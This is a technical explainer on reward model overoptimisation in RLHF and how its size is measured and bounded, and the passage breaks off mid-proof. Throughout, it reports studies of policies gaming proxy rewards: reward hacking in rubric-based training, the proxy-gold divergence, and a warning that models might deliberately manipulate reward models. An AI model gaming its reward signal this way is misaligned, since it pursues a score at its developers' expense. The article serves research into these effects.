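# Reward model overoptimisation and divergence from the intended target

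## How a reward model stands in for expert judgement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response. Developers use reward models to train language models because no formula can measure many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or sound legal reasoning. Experts judge a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2.

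The reward model's score only predicts what experts would think, and it is sometimes wrong. Light training against the score generally improves the language model. Heavy training tends to teach it to produce answers that the score overrates, so the score keeps rising while the answers' real quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The method is hard to apply to law because lawyers disagree about what the law requires and the law changes. Grading a written answer about the law also differs from checking whether an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, has acted lawfully.

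### From an intended target to comparisons

Suppose a developer's *intended target* is a model that gives tenants correct and usable advice on getting a deposit back. The developer can pay lawyers to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Most developers begin with this kind of training, and the resulting model normally becomes the *reference policy*, the starting point for later optimisation. But written answers are expensive, and often there is no single right answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for switching to a different kind of data at this point, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

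An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each choice is a *comparison*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

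The label doesn't record whether the annotator cared about the name, the caveat or the fuller reply. It usually doesn't record how strong the preference was either. Lambert describes some early projects that let annotators mark strength on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. The label also records only that one response was judged better than the other, so one still wins when both misstate the law.

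### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard tool for this step is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, $r$, and makes the probability that a judge prefers A to B a logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

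If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that judges will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. The added constant can differ between prompts, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. If an answer about deposits scores higher than an answer about eviction, that therefore isn't evidence that the deposit answer is better.

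To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so the less probable choice leads to a larger correction. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook that developers typically make a single pass through the data so that the reward model doesn't memorise the comparisons.

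In its basic form, Bradley and Terry's formula assumes that all annotators are noisy judges of one shared scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. This matters a lot for expert work, because an even split between A and B might mean that the two answers are equally good or that two camps of lawyers strongly disagree, and the fitted scores are the same in both cases.

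### Two ways to optimise against the score

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *proxy reward* is the score the reward model gives the policy's responses. Developers have two main ways to increase the proxy reward.

With reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the most common algorithm for this in RLHF, limits how much the policy can change in one update, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

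*Best-of-n sampling* does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This crude method can work surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, picking the best of 64 responses beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. Part of the advantage may have come from the browsing, since 64 attempts visit many more websites than one. However, each answer takes 64 times the computation.

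### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Anyone who wants to say "this much optimisation is safe and this much is not" needs a measure of optimisation that applies before anybody knows whether the answers improved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

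The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial policy. It is the average, over the optimised policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response $y$'s probability after optimisation and its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A prompt might have only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. If optimisation shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gives the first response, the divergence reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence can be much larger only when the policy favours responses that were rare under the reference policy. If it always gives a response that had probability 0.001 under the reference policy, the divergence is about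 6.9 nats.

Developers who use reinforcement learning often maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for this distance, $\tau \times D_{\text{KL}}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is found by multiplying each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its proxy reward, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, if the proxy rewards are 1 and 0 and $\tau = 1$, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, at a distance of 0.11 nats. With $\tau = 0.25$, the share rises to 98% and the distance to 0.60 nats.

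For best-of-n sampling no training run is necessary, because the distance follows from n. Rank every possible response by proxy reward and describe each by its percentile, $u$, between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference policy lands evenly across that range. The highest of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives $\log n + (n-1) \times (\text{average of } \log u)$, and for the highest of n draws the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. So

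$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. By the same ranking argument, the selected response has a higher proxy reward than a fresh draw from the reference policy with probability n/(n+1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring one reference draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
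| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The distance grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 5.9 to 10 nats takes 60 times as many draws. For the distance it covers, though, best-of-n is close to optimal at raising the proxy reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves both formulas and compares the method with the theoretical optimum at the same KL divergence. The largest shortfall, at n = 2, is under one percentage point. This does not imply that an expert would find the answers better.

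The KL formula also has a condition that many papers leave out. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, and that it is close to the true value only when every single response is very unlikely. In their counterexample, a prompt has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. With n = 10, the worse response is selected only if all ten draws produce it, a chance of 1 in 1,024. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the formula's value rises without limit while the true value stays below log 2. Long free-text answers normally meet the condition, but a yes-or-no ruling on whether a contract clause is valid does not.

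Six nats of KL divergence from best-of-n sampling do not represent the same optimisation pressure as six nats from reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not in which direction. A change in wording habits unrelated to the reward increases KL divergence without changing the score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot and increase it only slightly.

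### Two gaps

Expert judgement stands in for the intended target, the reward model is trained to predict that judgement, and the policy is trained to score well on the reward model. Divergence from the target can arise at two of these three steps, and the remedies differ.

One gap lies between the reward model and expert judgement. The reward model has limited capacity and learns from a limited set of comparisons. The most useful comparisons are between responses from the reference policy or a similar one. Optimisation then moves the policy towards responses unlike any that the annotators saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because those tokens got high scores by accident during training. An expert would reject such a response, so showing it to one reveals the gap. More comparisons and a larger reward model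 should narrow it.

The other gap is between expert judgement and the intended target, and it appears when an expert approves of a bad response. A lawyer with ten minutes to compare two memos might pick the one with the confident tone and miss that a court has overruled the main case it relies on. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to reward the confident tone, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions only makes it copy the mistake more exactly. The gap widens when the target is lawful conduct by an agent, because a comparison of two written answers does not show what the agent did.

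Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Much of the experimental literature studies only the first link, between the reward model and the judge it imitates. OpenAI acknowledges that human preferences can miss what people really care about, but sets the issue aside to study a setting where the true objective is available. Such experiments often use a *gold reward*, a fixed and stronger score that stands in for the true judge. They can show how far a policy departs from that judge, but not whether the judge was right.

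### Overoptimisation, overfitting and Goodhart's law

Overoptimisation resembles overfitting, but the usual test for overfitting doesn't catch it. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples, so its results on those examples improve while its results on fresh examples of the same task get worse. The standard safeguard is to hold some examples back and watch the score on them. An overoptimised policy can pass that check because it has become better at earning a high proxy reward, even on fresh prompts. The fault is in the proxy reward, which the check relies on. Overfitting can still play a part, since a reward model that overfits its comparisons predicts the experts' judgements less accurately and leaves the policy more errors to exploit.

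The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had most reliably tracked nominal incomes, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was often worst for the measure the authorities had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reproduced in *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern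 used it in 1997.

In the economic case, banks and borrowers had reasons to change their behaviour once a target was in force, and Goodhart adds that officials had reasons to make the target look met. Reward model overoptimisation does not require anyone to have such a motive. The reward model's parameters usually stay fixed while the policy trains, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled responses is enough to favour those that the model overrates. Researchers who study Goodhart's law in AI distinguish four kinds of effect that can make a proxy stop tracking its target. The law does not specify how much optimisation it takes for the true score to start falling, whether one nat or ten.

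## Measuring the divergence against a known judge

To find out how much optimisation is too much, researchers have to score policies at many distances from the reference policy with both the reward model and the judge it imitates. This gets expensive when the judge is a person. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator of human feedback, researchers paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one model's answers to 805 instructions. At that rate, a study of 200 policies would cost about $48,000, and far more if the judges were lawyers. With 805 instructions, each win rate would still have an uncertainty of roughly 1.7 percentage points, as large as some of the differences between training methods.

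In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the judge with a model. They used GPT-3-era models, which are weak by current standards, so their specific numbers are out of date. Most later measurements of overoptimisation still use their design.

### The gold-model experiment

OpenAI had already trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues treated this model's score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. A reference policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. The researchers held back 10% of the labels for testing and used the other 90,000 to train a series of smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as imperfect proxies for the gold reward. They dropped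 two even smaller models that did little better than guessing.

The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because the researchers had found that it widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Since a gold label takes little computation, they could track both scores throughout optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold gain of 1.25 therefore means that the average response scores 1.25 standard deviations higher.

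The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. One sample prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" with 10 draws and a muddled description of a tornado with 100. Between the two, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. With 30,000 draws on the riddle, the answer with the highest proxy score was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55.

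### The fitted laws and their peaks

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. For best-of-n sampling the gain over the reference policy followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain.

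The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Putting that distance back into the formula gives a peak gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak distance and so four times the KL divergence. (One caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

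This example uses illustrative values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which do not come from the experiments. The last column uses the formula from the previous section to convert each distance into a number of draws.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain | Draws needed (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | about 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | about 150 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | about 1,400 |
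| 3 | 9 | 1.20 | about 22,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | about 24 million |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | about 196 billion |

The curve is flat near its peak. Increasing the number of draws from 150 to 1,400 adds only 0.05 to the gold gain, and increasing it to 22,000 loses that 0.05. Going far past the peak is impractical because each further step along the curve multiplies the number of draws. A developer with these coefficients would waste a lot of computation on best-of-n long before it did much harm to the answers.

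For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. It reaches zero at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain there is $\beta$ times that distance. All of the gain has gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.72$ (7.4 nats), the gain there is 1.36, and the curve is back to zero at $d = 7.39$ (55 nats). The constants don't transfer between the two laws. The best-of-n values of 1 and 0.2, put into the reinforcement-learning formula, would place the peak at about 3,000 nats.

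An overlong PPO run faces no obstacle comparable to the 196 billion draws. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold reward peaks at step 1,000, the law implies that the whole gain is gone by about step 2,700.

The researchers found both formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, without deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite. A variant with $\log(1 + d)$ fixes this but made worse predictions at large distances. A power law needed an extra constant and ended up close to the logarithm.

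The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it predicted results the researchers had not yet collected. They settled on its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still described the gold reward well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their test of the reinforcement-learning law was weaker, because they fitted it to the low-KL part of curves they had already collected and checked it against the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly in a straight line with $d$, but a straight-line fit predicted it poorly. So the laws give the gold reward at a chosen distance, but not the size of the gap a developer would see between it and the proxy reward.

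### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. The position of that law's peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest change in $\beta$ moves it a long way. In the illustrative example, cutting $\beta$ by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 to 9.8. A better proxy therefore allows much more optimisation before the peak in reinforcement learning, but a small error in estimating $\beta$ also puts the predicted peak far from the real one.

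More comparisons helped too, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A reward model that always guesses 50–50 has a loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and four passes through the same data reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the gain came from new judgements rather than extra training on old ones. Larger proxies improved faster once past the threshold but did not reach it much sooner. The researchers noted that this last result contradicted other internal findings and might be an accident of the setup.

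"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The researchers expected the larger policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

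### Why nats do not compare methods

The two laws share a horizontal axis, but PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods search. Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy and so stays close to it, while each PPO update builds on the previous ones, so the changes accumulate.

PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, since both optimise it. Early on, PPO still needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it peaks at a higher gold reward. A safe limit in nats found with best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to a PPO run.

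The distances for best-of-n come from a formula that Beirami and colleagues proved to be only an upper bound. If the response the proxy scores highest is a two-word answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand draws, the true distance can't exceed 6.9 nats, but at n = 60,000 the formula gives 10. For prompts with short answers, the right-hand end of the published curve may be stretched, though it's unclear by how much.

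### The same hump without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the result in the previous section that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\tau}$. Turned round, that equation expresses the reward through the policy:

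$$r(y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

DPO replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression and adjusts the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices. The constant cancels because the formula uses only differences between scores. Two related methods use different losses. IPO uses a squared error that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, and SLiC uses a loss that falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

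These methods also overoptimise, even though they have no learned score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three on a public set of 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they asked GPT-4 whether it preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 held-out posts. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. A smaller check with a different model (Gemma2-2b) and dataset gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC.

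The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data confirm that the win rate rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they are not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

Smaller models overoptimised sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The earlier result that policy size makes no difference can still hold, because in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore a larger reward model, and larger reward models resisted overoptimisation better in the original experiment too.

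Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how weakly the comparisons constrain the model's probabilities. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the first two responses are equally likely. Giving each a probability of one half satisfies that, but so does giving almost all the probability to the third response, which no annotator saw, and splitting the rest equally between the first two. Real data leave far more probabilities unconstrained in the same way. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

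### Replications with current models

The closest replication of the original experiment is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest training set has 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, enough to reach about 8 nats, and looked for the n at which the gold reward peaked. The next section covers their main result, a joint law for data and KL divergence. A single smooth curve fitted their proxies from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold of 2,000 comparisons may be specific to the GPT-3 setup. They also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, and found the same trend with a little more scatter. They selected or reweighted responses that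 the reference policy had already generated, and did not train any policies.

Other recent work uses rubric-based rewards, in which a language model checks each response against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training reward, and a panel of three leading models from different companies evaluated the results. The training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score soon levelled off. The researchers also examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at each checkpoint. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

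On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the same policy peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a much stronger judge was still improving when training ended. With the stronger judge, the panel still unanimously rejected 15–21% of the newly credited medical criteria, but that share did not grow.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper fall. They trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold judge on benchmarks that differed from the training questions. For the largest policy, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives each run's best gold score and its average gold score over steps 400 to 600, for the standard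 training method.

| Policy size | Medical: best | Medical: late average | Science: best | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Larger policies write better answers, but the fall shows no trend with policy size. The mid-sized policy falls the most in both subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in wrongly credited criteria across policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both results agree with the original finding that policy size matters little.

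The exception is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), who trained policies to write stories. Their proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories, and they updated the policies on fresh pairs using a version of DPO. When the proxy wrote out its reasoning before choosing, larger policies peaked earlier. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320 and the one with 8 billion at about step 130, while two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. When the proxy answered directly, larger policies did better. The study compares policies by training step because it has no dependable measurements of KL divergence at each step. A larger policy may peak earlier because it moves further from its starting point per step, but this is uncertain because the larger policy moved less far in the 2022 experiment.

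Raychev and colleagues broadly agree with the older result on proxy size and extend it. A 4-billion-parameter policy did better with a 14-billion-parameter judge than with one of its own size, at least when the judge answered directly. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

They also give reason to doubt Gao and colleagues' suggestion, made on weak evidence, that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons should hold up equally well under optimisation. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs than the direct ones at every size, yet they trained the worse policy in seven of eight matched runs. One judge trained a better policy at a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy than at a later one with 82.3%. Among models of one size, Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship between how well the policy's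 implicit reward predicted preferences and how good its summaries were. A developer who picks the reward model with the best test accuracy may not be picking the one that holds up best under optimisation.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, which is fair for the existence of the hump but too strong for its position. The run with the stronger rubric judge also suggests that the hump isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that overstates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the responses perfectly, so best-of-n with it can't make the answers worse at any n. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe four possible outcomes of optimising at the time of use: steady improvement,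 the familiar rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

### What a model judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the judge and the intended target. If a gold model trained on lawyers' choices shared their bias toward a confident tone, the gold reward would rise as a policy learned to sound confident.

The gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle about holes and water, the answer about potholes has a higher gold score than "A sponge". The 2022 proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, and the researchers warned that reward models may be substantially correlated. If a proxy and a gold model overrate the same thing, the experiment counts exploiting it as an improvement, so it may understate how badly a real judge would rate the policy.

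In one setting of the story-writing study, 94% of the stories by the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line. The gold model came from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies. It was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs, which is weak evidence that it can judge machine-written stories after heavy optimisation. Raychev and colleagues then asked a different, much larger Qwen3 judge to compare stories from policies trained with direct and reasoning judges. It preferred the stories from direct-judge policies in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking.

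Yang and colleagues partly defend the design by arguing that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't produce the divergence. A gold judge that always scores ten points too high raises the whole curve by ten points, but it can't make the curve fall while the proxy's curve rises. The divergence is therefore informative even when the size of the gap isn't. The argument doesn't cover a gold judge whose errors change with the policy's style, which could bend the curve by itself. To make that less likely, the researchers separately examined which criteria the proxy judge over-credited.

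Mahmoud and colleagues used several judges from different companies, which reduces the dependence on any one model. These judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but they used the same rubrics as the training judge. When the researchers gave strong judges no rubric and asked which answer was better overall, those judges preferred answers from the model before the training, even where the training judge was also strong.

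Gao and colleagues also warned in their 2022 paper that the scaling laws might break down for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this.

The best reason to think that the hump isn't an artefact of models judging models comes from *AlpacaFarm*, which trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices, optimised policies against them and had crowdworkers judge the results. The win rate rose and then fell. A simulated crowd of 13 differently prompted model judges, with random errors added to its training labels, reproduced the pattern. A single GPT-4 judge did not, although it agreed with the human majority more often than the simulated crowd did. GPT-4 was much more consistent than people are, and the paper suggests that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model and so an earlier decline. Noise can't be the whole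 explanation, since the hump also appeared in the 2022 experiment, whose labels had none. But the choice of judge changed which method looked better. With GPT-4 as the judge, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, but with human annotators PPO won 55% of comparisons against a fixed rival model and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

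## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a reward model and then varied how hard they optimised against it. A developer with money for labels has a related question: how much further can the policy safely go if the reward model has ten times as many comparisons behind it? Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean formula. Aouad and colleagues propose one. Write $M$ for the number of comparisons and $K$ for the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, that the developer allows. The largest attainable gain in gold reward then grows roughly in proportion to

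$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

The limit is the smaller of the KL budget $K$ and $\log M$, which grows with the number of comparisons. Increasing either one adds nothing once it is well above the other.

### A simplified model of preference data

The formula comes from a simple model with a large set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, each response is *admissible*, meaning that it is a candidate answer, with probability $p$, regardless of its reward. The dataset consists of $M$ pairs of responses, each with a label for the one with the higher gold reward. In a second version, the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompts will come later.

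The reference policy does not depend on the rewards, so its responses have an average reward of $\mu$. The optimised policy uses the dataset to select one of the admissible responses. Its gain, $\Delta$, is its average gold reward minus $\mu$.

Real prompts rarely share an answer word for word, so "response" in this model has to mean something like a kind of answer. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a stylised measure of how well judgements on one prompt carry over to others. In a closely related model, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) make a similar grouping explicit, putting similar outcomes into cells and giving every outcome in a cell the same reward.

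For any optimised policy, however the developer uses the comparisons, the theorem states that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two independent parts, one for each quantity inside the brackets.

### The limit from the KL budget

Imagine the same rewards, dataset and prompt twice over. In one copy the reference policy picks the response, and in the other the optimised policy does. Only the pick differs, so the KL divergence between the two copies is the policy's own divergence, which is at most $K$. A standard inequality then relates averages in the two copies. For any quantity $f$,

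$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{f}]$$

The right-hand side is easy to work out because the reference policy ignores rewards, which makes the reward of its pick an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. Let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which the reward exceeds $\mu$, for some positive number $t$. For a normal distribution the last term is then $t^2\sigma^2/2$. (If no response is admissible, the policy falls back on a reward of exactly $\mu$, which only lowers the term.) Dividing through by $t$ gives

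$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so the best bound comes from the $t$ that minimises the right-hand side, which is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Substituting it gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Shifting the whole bell curve of rewards upwards raises the average reward with the least KL divergence, and a shift of $k$ standard deviations uses $k^2/2$ nats. A limit of 2 nats therefore caps the gain at two standard deviations, and 8 nats caps it at four. Since $\sqrt{K}$ is the distance $d$ in the fitted laws, the gain can rise at most linearly with $d$. This agrees with the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

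This half of the result isn't new. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same ceiling for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so rewards don't have to be exactly normal. No training algorithm can exceed this ceiling unless the reference policy produces very high-reward responses more often than a normal distribution would.

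### The limit from the data

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses. It gives no information about other responses, so their expected reward stays at $\mu$. The policy can therefore gain only by picking admissible responses that are in the dataset, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of those.

Now suppose, generously, that the policy knows the exact gold reward of each of them. Its best move is to pick the highest. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the highest reward exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Because the highest reward is one of the rewards on the list, $e^{tZ}$ can't be larger than 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the whole list, where $R_i$ is the gold reward of response $i$. Each term in the sum averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

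$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

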